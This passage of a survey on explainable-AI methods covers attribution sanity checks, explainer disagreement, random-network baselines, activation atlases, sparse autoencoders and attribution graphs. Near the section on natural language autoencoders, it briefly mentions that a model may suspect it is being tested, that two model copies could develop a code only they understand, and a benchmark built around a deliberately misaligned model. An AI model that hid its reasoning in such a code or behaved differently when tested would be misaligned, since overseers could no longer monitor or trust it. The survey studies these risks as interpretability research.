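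Whether a map passes the test can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to a network for medical images that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed and would count as a clear failure. But the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce, which would count as a clear pass.

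Researchers still use the test, sometimes with fixes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as one of several checks. The maps from one of its methods, SplitLRP, barely changed when the researchers randomised the last three fully connected layers, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

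Passing these checks is weak evidence for an attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the network's parameters only to seed a random-number generator would pass easily and explain nothing. Failing them is a better reason to doubt a method, but given the experiments with two objects, a user should check whether the failure depends on the choice of images.

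Another common test deletes the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how much the output falls. It has similar weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that the result depends on the size of the deleted parts, what replaces them and which class's score the researcher measures.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Hospitals would like attribution to reveal when a diagnostic network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it can by deliberately training networks to rely on such signals.

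The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The networks trained on hand X-rays estimated bone age, and the researchers put a hospital tag on the training images of one age group. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on its cue, the researchers added the cue to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class associated with it. They classified a network as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

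They then computed heat maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the range across the four methods for the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged image: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
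| Normal network, tagged image: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the maps of a reliant and a normal network | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows the most favorable result for attribution. When a user already suspects the tag and looks at tagged images, the maps usually highlight it. But the second row shows that the maps often highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. For dogs, the gradient's maps resembled the tag slightly more in the normal network (0.76) than in the network that relied on the tag (0.71). So a highlighted tag is only a reason to test the network by adding or removing the tag, as the researchers did.

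The third row represents a user who does not suspect the tag and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user, and a study with 200 participants in the same paper supports that conclusion. The figures support it less clearly, because the similarity for three of the four methods was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps therefore did differ from a normal network's, but a hospital with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and two normal networks might differ just as much.

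The reply *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation in this situation. It argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues after all.

None of the four methods reliably showed that the network relied on the blurred background. A heat map can mark a tag because the tag is in one place, but it is less clear how it would show that the network responds to the sharpness of a large area. Many real cues may be more like the blur than the tag. The paper cites a network for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image.

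### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Users often run several methods, hoping that agreement between them will make the explanation more trustworthy. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often the methods agree. They first asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement and turned the answers into six measures.

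Suppose one method lists debt, income and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another lists income, debt and length of employment. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two of their three features. Rank agreement is 0, because no feature holds the same position in both. Other measures show whether the methods agree that a feature helped or harmed the applicant, and whether they rank pairs of features in the same order.

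The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The data included 4,937 defendants with risk scores for reoffending (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders, with a negative rank correlation. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan applicant data, which had 20 features. For the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

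On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Even a fairly high feature agreement on the defendants may mean little, because two random lists of five features out of seven would share 71% of their features on average. Rank agreement naturally falls as the number of features grows, which probably explains part of the difference between the defendants and the loan applicants, as Krishna and colleagues suggest.

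Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 10), the gradient gives scores of 2 and 1, and gradient × input gives 2 and 10. The gradient correctly shows that the output is more sensitive to x₁, and gradient × input correctly shows that x₂ contributes more to this output. In the experiments, the gradient usually agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other, as one would expect if the pairs measure different things.

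All of these methods present their scores as feature importance, so a refused applicant who receives the top three reasons from one method cannot know that another would have given different ones. A lender could also choose the method that gives the most convenient reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods agree more. This could help if it makes the model simpler, since the methods are less likely to disagree about a simple function. But methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so a lender would still have to check the scores against changes in the model's output.

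### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis seemed to show areas of its brain responding to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that heat maps, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with some alternative.

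The simplest alternative is the same network with random parameters. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies scores as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was apparently already in the words and survived a pass through random layers.

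Comparing a trained model with copies that have random layers can confirm a finding as well as reject one. In another experiment, probes on pythia-160m, a small language model, estimated the location of places from their names. In the final layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random copies, so training had contributed to their performance.

The paper does not test attribution experimentally, but it suggests measuring how well attribution scores match the effects of changing the network, and comparing this match between trained and random networks. A method that explained every network perfectly would fail this test, because it would do just as well on the random networks as on the trained ones. The comparison is therefore better suited to testing claims about what a network has learned than to testing whether attribution scores are faithful.

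Several explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. In one of the paper's examples, two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. With B switched off, A alone produces the right output, and with A switched off, B does. A researcher who tests only one of these cases could report the unit left on as the explanation. The full explanation involves both units, and the researcher can find it only by setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 and seeing the output change.

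More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, so the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations. For Dave the lawyer in Captum's tutorial, it might be accurate to report that either his occupation or his city alone is enough for the model to predict golf. Shapley values of one half for each feature would not distinguish this model from one that requires both.

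## Building new explanation methods from published parts

Since 2018, developers have combined feature visualisation with attribution, often adding existing methods for clustering, compression or model editing. Researchers can use these combinations to answer questions that no single method can, but the errors of each method carry over into the combined one.

### From one photograph to a few groups of units

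*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is the model for much of this work. To explain how GoogLeNet classifies a photograph of a Labrador, the software goes through four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the cube of activations in one hidden layer.
2. Pair each channel with its feature visualisation and sort the channels by activation. The researchers call the result a semantic dictionary.
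3. Estimate each channel's effect on a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient.
4. Combine channels and positions that are active together into a few groups.

The dictionary uses pictures because words would lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to detect different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness, and surroundings.

An invented layer with three channels and three positions shows the arithmetic. For simplicity, each channel has the same gradient at every position.

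| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Ball channel | Effect on Labrador logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Right ear | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Mouth | 0 | 1 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Total activation | 10 | 6 | 5 | |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | |
| Effect on Labrador logit | 5.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 4.6 |

The last column shows which places in the photograph mattered, and the bottom row shows which detectors mattered. Neither shows that the floppy-ear channel at the right ear contributed 3.0 by itself. A user would have to look at single neurons to see that, and a real layer has tens of thousands of them.

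Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces this number. It approximates the table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

A ≈ W · H

Each row of H describes a group as a mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each group is present at each position. The example needs only two groups. The first is (2, 1, 0), meaning two parts floppy ear to one part fur, with a strength of 2 at the left ear and 3 at the right ear. The second is (0, 1, 5), with a strength of 1 at the mouth. The first group raises the Labrador logit by 5.5 and the second lowers it by 0.9, so the total is still 4.6.

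The invented table splits perfectly into two groups, but a real layer does not, so the software looks for the closest fit and loses some information. What it loses depends on what the user chooses to fit. Fitting the activations shows what the network detected, fitting the gradients shows what would change the output, and fitting the attribution scores shows what produced this output. Suppose a fourth channel had an activation of only 0.2 but a gradient of 10. It would raise the logit by 2.0, more than the fur channel does, yet a factorisation of the activations could drop it with hardly any loss of fit. The groups also apply to only one photograph, so the software has to compute new ones for the next.

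The researchers chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they acknowledged that the same method may produce less readable results on other networks. For polysemantic neurons, they suggested showing several visualisations of each neuron or looking for better directions than single neurons. They also noted that an attribution score can depend on the order in which the inputs change. They did not think this was the main problem, but proposed that the software show users how much the order matters.

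The layers that shrink the image put checkerboard patterns into the gradients used for the position scores too. The researchers cancelled out these patterns by replacing the true gradient of those layers with a smoother version. This makes the maps easier to read, but anyone who reuses the code will be working with gradients that are not exactly the network's own.

### A map of a million activations

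An activation atlas extends this approach from one photograph to a whole dataset. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined two existing methods, feature visualisation and activation × gradient, with a map. They ran a million random training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used a program called UMAP to place similar activations near each other on a flat surface. They then divided the surface into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image for each average. They labelled each cell with the class it supported most.

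The researchers used the atlas to find a flaw in the network. When they compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball". The network also seemed to use its steam-locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks.

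Single examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so the researchers tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of photographs, or 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each one. The researchers also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up the original object.

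Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2018 article, so the atlas does not show how well outsiders could use these parts. The atlas's averages can also hide important features if the grid cells are too large, and different settings for the map can produce different layouts. An auditor could not easily compare two versions of a model, because similar features appear in unrelated places on the two maps.

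### Clustering explanations to find a defect

Another way to study a whole dataset is to compute a heat map for every image and look for unusual groups among the maps. If most heat maps for photographs of horses are centred on the horse, but a small cluster is centred on a corner, the network may be using something in that corner. This technique, spectral relevance analysis, combines LRP with standard clustering methods.

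*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* describes three packages. Zennit computes the heat maps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays each cluster next to the original images. Making the parts fit together also takes work. For instance, LRP can give poor results when a network contains certain layers, so Zennit temporarily merges those layers with their neighbours.

As a demonstration, the developers reproduced a known finding about an older type of image classifier. The horse photographs in one small cluster all had a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heat maps showed that the classifier relied mainly on this notice.

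Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used the technique to look for defects nobody had pointed out. They studied VGG16, a standard network that another group had designed, trained on the public ImageNet photographs. They scored each of the 1,000 classes by how clearly its heat maps separated into clusters, and inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the highest-scoring classes, the score predicted well which ones contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, it was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained such cues.

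The heat maps drew attention to several things that should not identify an object:

- a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks;
- the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles;
- Chinese characters printed across photographs of cartons;
- men's bare upper bodies in photographs of swimming trunks.

The researchers then tested several suspected cues by adding each one to every test photograph, using 100 of the classes. A jigsaw cutting pattern made accuracy collapse. Further training with the pattern added to photographs of other classes brought accuracy on the altered photographs back to about 50%. The Chinese characters also lowered accuracy, and the same kind of training clearly helped. The garbage-truck watermark hardly affected accuracy, even though the heat maps had highlighted it.

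The carton result is probably the best evidence of a defect, because Chinese characters do not make an object a carton. The jigsaw result is larger but more ambiguous, since a cutting pattern is a reasonable way to recognise a jigsaw. Both results depend on people judging which cues are legitimate. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained normal examples, and the suspicious cluster ranked third.

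The technique can also miss defects. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with one digit coloured in 20% of its training images. The network for the digit 8 made many mistakes when every test image had that colour, but its clustering score was close to zero. The network for the digit 1 had a high score but made comparatively few mistakes. The developers later checked the software on small photographs, adding a grey square to half the images of one class. Every network trained on these images relied on the square, but the clustering score rose considerably in only some settings.

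### From explaining a model to editing it

If a unit really causes an output, changing the unit should change the output. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, built this idea into the method itself. Flovik works for DNV, a company outside the groups that published most of the parts. The method reuses a sparse autoencoder to find features, activation maximisation to visualise them, and a version of Grad-CAM that shows where in an image a feature is active. The main addition is a permanent edit to the network's final layer:

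w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is the weight from one activation to one class, c measures how much the chosen feature contributes to that activation, and α is the strength of the edit. Weights that depend heavily on the feature shrink quickly, and the others hardly change.

Suppressing the "church" feature in ResNet-18, a small image network, reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other nine classes nearly unaffected. This shows that the edit works but is weaker evidence that the feature's description is right. Flovik achieved much the same result with ROME, an editing method that uses the activations from a single example and needs no sparse autoencoder or visualisation.

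A second feature responds to tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. The network apparently needs the tower shape to recognise some old, column-shaped pumps, but can recognise churches by other parts, such as stained glass. A person looking only at the visualisation would probably have expected the opposite.

SALVE also estimates how strong an edit must be to remove all the evidence for a class, and a simple case shows how a linear approximation can go wrong here. Suppose two activations contribute 6 and 2 to the church logit, with c equal to 0.8 and 0.1. The linear formula divides the total by its initial rate of decline:

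α ≈ (6 + 2) / (0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 2) = 8 / 5 = 1.6

But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 1.25 and cannot fall further, while the second declines so slowly that the total reaches zero only at α = 10. The conditions for the linear formula held in most cases for ResNet-18 but failed in most cases for a vision transformer, so Flovik also solved the exact equation numerically.

Ten sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points learned different sets of features, so an auditor could get a different list of features on a second run. Suppressing the main church feature still had almost the same effect each time. The main experiments used only ten easily distinguished classes. On a dataset with 100 classes, the features overlapped more, and strong edits affected other classes too.

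### Concepts in language models

Interpreto applies a similar sequence to text. Poché and colleagues connected existing libraries so that a user can carry out four steps in one program:

1. Split a language model at a chosen layer and collect its activations on a set of texts, using the library nnsight.
2. Learn a smaller set of recurring patterns, called concepts, mostly with methods from the library Overcomplete.
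3. Label each concept, either with the words that activate it most or by asking another language model for a description.
4. Estimate how much each concept matters, for instance by multiplying its activation by the gradient.

In the example, the first three steps took less than three minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The software found 20 concepts in a small Qwen model from 100 news texts, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled them. Five of the first ten labels meant almost the same thing: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". The Qwen model may have five different concepts related to names, or GPT-4.1-nano's labels may leave out what distinguishes them.

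Poché and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can be hard to interpret because of the model, the learned concepts or the labelling, and that researchers lack ways to determine which is at fault. A user can't tell from the labels either. Poché and colleagues recommend checking explanations by removing parts of the model and by testing altered inputs.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed training examples as a further building block. A user could then ask which photographs had led the network to classify this image as a Labrador, or which had led the floppy-ear detector to raise the Labrador score. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that now addresses the first kind of question for large language models by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if a training example were missing.

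The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. Bergson offers several methods for approximating the result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, and compared each method's predictions with the results of 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
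|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several versions saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

An outsider who downloads a finished model usually has no record of how it was trained, so they can use the most accurate method only on further training they do themselves. All four methods also require the training data, which a company that supplies a model to a bank or hospital may not share.

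Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC by removing the training tokens it identified as important. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained it further on biological texts, and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. Its loss (a measure of error) on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random. The comparison matters because removing any tenth of the training data could have harmed the model.

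### How errors compound

In a combined method, each step relies on the previous step's output being correct. Suppose the channel labelled "floppy ear" in the Labrador example responds to any soft, hanging brown shape, including a leather strap. Suppose also that removing it would lower the logit by only 1.5 instead of 5.0, because other ear detectors would compensate. Factorisation then merges this channel with fur. The user sees a clear picture of a furry ear with a score of 5.5, and cannot tell from the picture that the label is too narrow or the score too high.

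A method built from fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If the label, the estimated effect and the grouping are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Grouping can also hide effects that cancel out. If a group consists of one channel that raises the logit by 3 and another that lowers it by 3, the group scores zero and looks irrelevant.

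A developer can test the whole chain by writing down a prediction based on the explanation and then changing the model or the input. For the Labrador, the prediction is that the logit will fall by 5.0 without the floppy-ear channel. The developer sets that channel's activations to zero, runs the rest of the network and measures the change. A fall of 1.5 would show that the linear estimate was wrong. The developer should also remove randomly chosen channels with about the same total activation. If that lowers the logit by 1.5 too, the floppy-ear channel has no more effect on the logit than the random ones.

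| Step | Error the final picture can hide | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The channel also responds to other things | Cover the ears in new photographs and see whether its activation falls |
| Activation × gradient | The effect is not proportional to the activation | Set the channel to zero and rerun the network |
| Grouping | A weakly active but influential channel is missing | Keep only the named groups and see whether the output survives |
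| Choice of images | The sample lacks the cases that matter | Repeat the tests on images from the hospital or lender that uses the model |

Removing a channel tests whether it affects the output but not whether its label is right, so the developer also needs the test with covered ears. Removal can miss a real cause when either of two channels is enough to produce the output, so the developer should remove channels together as well as one at a time. Setting a channel to zero may put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. Replacing the activation with the channel's average over other photographs reduces this problem, but the result depends on which photographs the developer averages.

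These tests need many images chosen in advance, because a single success, like the whale with the baseball, may not be representative. They also need access to the model's internals to switch off the channel that supposedly detects the dog's ears. A black-box method can only change the image, for example by covering the ears.

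## Open tools for looking inside language models

Someone has to find and label a floppy-ear detector before a developer can switch it off. This has been harder in language models than in image networks, and researchers spent several years looking for better parts to label than single neurons, though some returned to neurons in late 2026.

### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. In language-model research, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the MLPs.

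Feature visualisation makes many small changes to an image, such as raising a red value from 0.50 to 0.51. Text can't be changed this gradually because it is made of discrete tokens. Software can adjust the numbers that represent a token, but the result usually doesn't match any real token. Testing every possible text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens. Researchers therefore usually run a large collection of text through the model and look at the passages that activate a unit most. As with photographs, the strongest examples may not show what the unit does at moderate activations.

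For many neurons, these passages had no obvious connection. Cammarata cites two discouraging results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

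*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so a label from one layer might not apply in the next. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so researchers couldn't point to a single neuron that stored, for example, the capital of France.

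### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, a second network with a much larger set of units might be able to separate the mixed features. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f

Here x is the model's list of activations, f holds the strength of each feature in the dictionary, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

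‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the dictionary has three features: "money" points in the direction (1, 0), "football" in the direction (0, 1), and "transfer fees" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3 × money + 4 × football, or as 5 × transfer fees. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when the autoencoder uses the single feature.

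The dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still give the wrong explanation. For example, an article about transfer fees and an article about a bank that sponsors a football club might produce the same activations. The explanation would be "transfer fees" in both cases, which is wrong for the article about the bank.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ at 0.1, the total is lowest when "transfer fees" has a strength of 4.95, not 5. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. According to a joint report from five research groups (opening essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath), this "TopK" method needs less tuning but can leave many features that never activate.

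### What a published dictionary gives an outsider

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 provides them for Gemma 3. An outsider can download one, run their own text through the model and see which features activate. They can then look up each feature's page on Neuronpedia.

One Neuronpedia page describes one of 16,384 features in a dictionary trained on a middle layer of an early Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, labeled the feature "words related to safety and security". The page also shows that the closest single coordinate of the residual stream accounts for only 0.5% of the feature's direction, so looking at coordinates one at a time would not have revealed this feature.

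The examples on the page come from 24,576 web passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the feature also responds to a phrase that appears once in 50 million tokens, the page will probably not show that phrase. An auditor of a model that reads loan applications should therefore collect examples from loan applications before relying on the feature's label.

### Testing the dictionaries

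A common test replaces x with the reconstruction x̂ inside the model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in a series of forum posts titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, claimed that inserting even the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced the model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

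Developers had often reported the same results as the share of loss "recovered", which made them look much better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.3 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and rises to 10 when zeros replace them. The autoencoder then recovers (10 − 2.3) / (10 − 2.0), or 96%, of the loss. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 can erase the gains from a great deal of training, because the last small improvements in loss take the most computing power.

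Bushnaq's figure is a rough extrapolation in a forum post, and it concerns autoencoders from 2024. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the claim seemed true, but that the conversion into computing power was difficult and nobody really knew how to evaluate the quality of an autoencoder. He still expected autoencoders to be useful. An autoencoder that captures only some of a model's features can help researchers find something they would not have thought to look for, but they cannot use it to show that the model lacks a feature.

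Researchers can use randomly initialised models to test feature labels. The paper on dead salmon and AI pointed out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. One likely reason is that a random layer still turns the same word into the same numbers each time. An autoencoder could learn a feature that responds to "safety", "secure" and "guard" just because these words were in the text. Its label would accurately describe the text, but not anything the model had learned.

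Some features of a trained model may be meaningful, but a convincing label is weak evidence of that without a comparison with random copies of the model. Results can also vary between runs on the same model, as Flovik found with an image network.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train both copies together and reward them for accurate reconstruction.

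Sentences can express ideas that no fixed dictionary contains, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a code that only they understand. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. AI agents with this tool also did better than the baselines on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

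### Tracing one answer through the network

A list of active features does not show how the model used them, so attribution graphs add the connections between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on Anthropic's own models (*Circuit Tracing*, March 2025), and the library that Anthropic released that May applies it to open models.

One example uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The software analyses how the model does this in the following steps.

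**Replace the MLPs.** The software swaps the MLPs for transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the difference: an autoencoder rebuilds a set of activations, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP does to its input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

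Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ holds its output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a fairly active one. This mainly limits how many features are active, not how strong they are.

With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence.

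The software runs the prompt, measures how far each imitation is from the real MLP output, and adds the difference back as an error term specific to that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

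**Compute the links.** The strength of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the rate at which it changes the target. This is the activation × gradient calculation from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In an image network, it is only an approximation. Here it is exact, because with the attention patterns frozen and the MLPs replaced, everything between two features is linear.

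Suppose the "Analytics" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the feature for "say A as the second letter". The link is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the other links to the same target add up to 1.0, the target receives 3.0, and "Analytics" supplies two thirds of it. The library, *circuit-tracer*, finds all the links into one feature with a single backward pass, then moves on to the next. By default, it considers at most 7,500 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library, gives two reasons for this limit: the remaining features are unlikely to matter, and larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

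Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the software prunes it. It estimates how much each feature and link influences the output, directly or through others, and removes the weakest. With the settings that Ameisen and colleagues used, this usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes (features and other end points of links) while lowering the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links.

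To read the graph, a person looks at the passages that activate each remaining feature, labels it and groups similar features. In the acronym example, "Digital" leads to features for saying D first, "Analytics" to features for saying A second, and "Group" to features for saying G third. All three paths then lead to a feature for saying "DAG". Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym, support the same output.

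Grouping and labelling the features in an attribution graph depends heavily on the reader's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to do this with less human work, building on an open library and Neuronpedia's graphs.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the user tests it by changing a feature in that model and checking the result. In the invented figures above, removing "Analytics" should lower the input to "say A as the second letter" from 3.0 to 1.0. If it falls only to 2.5, the original model probably has another route that the graph missed. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such tests generally matched their graphs in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations.

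An outsider can build a graph for the same prompt in Gemma 2 with a few lines of code:

```
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(model, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N")
```

The result may differ from the published graph because Gemma is a different model. By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps the features responsible for 80% of the total influence and the links responsible for 98%, according to its documentation. People can also create graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code, and for Gemma 2 they can change features there too.

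### What the graph leaves out

An error term shows that something contributed to the output, but not what it was. Because the term has no incoming links, users can't trace where the contribution came from. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error terms to trace the important paths.

Making the substitute's predictions more accurate does not easily fix this. In an experiment with GPT-2, further training brought the substitute's predictions closer to the original's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's influence runs through features instead of error terms, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

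The graph also does not explain the frozen attention patterns. It shows what information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Digital". In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph would not show. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features too.

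Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. For addition, the graphs contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for a certain combination of inputs. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because their training rewards accurate outputs and doesn't require them to preserve how the model arranges numbers internally. The graphs could therefore lead to the right answer for every prompt and still misrepresent how the model adds.

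Several groups have reproduced the main findings. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own library, and Goodfire used the method to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. The graphs were generally sensible, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the features. Most of this work used small models, whose behaviour was often less interesting than Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

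An attribution graph is probably most useful to an auditor for choosing which experiment to run. If a language model recommends refusing a loan, the graph might show a path from the applicant's postcode to that recommendation. The auditor could then change the postcode and rerun the model. If the graph shows no path, the postcode could still have influenced it through an error term or an attention pattern.

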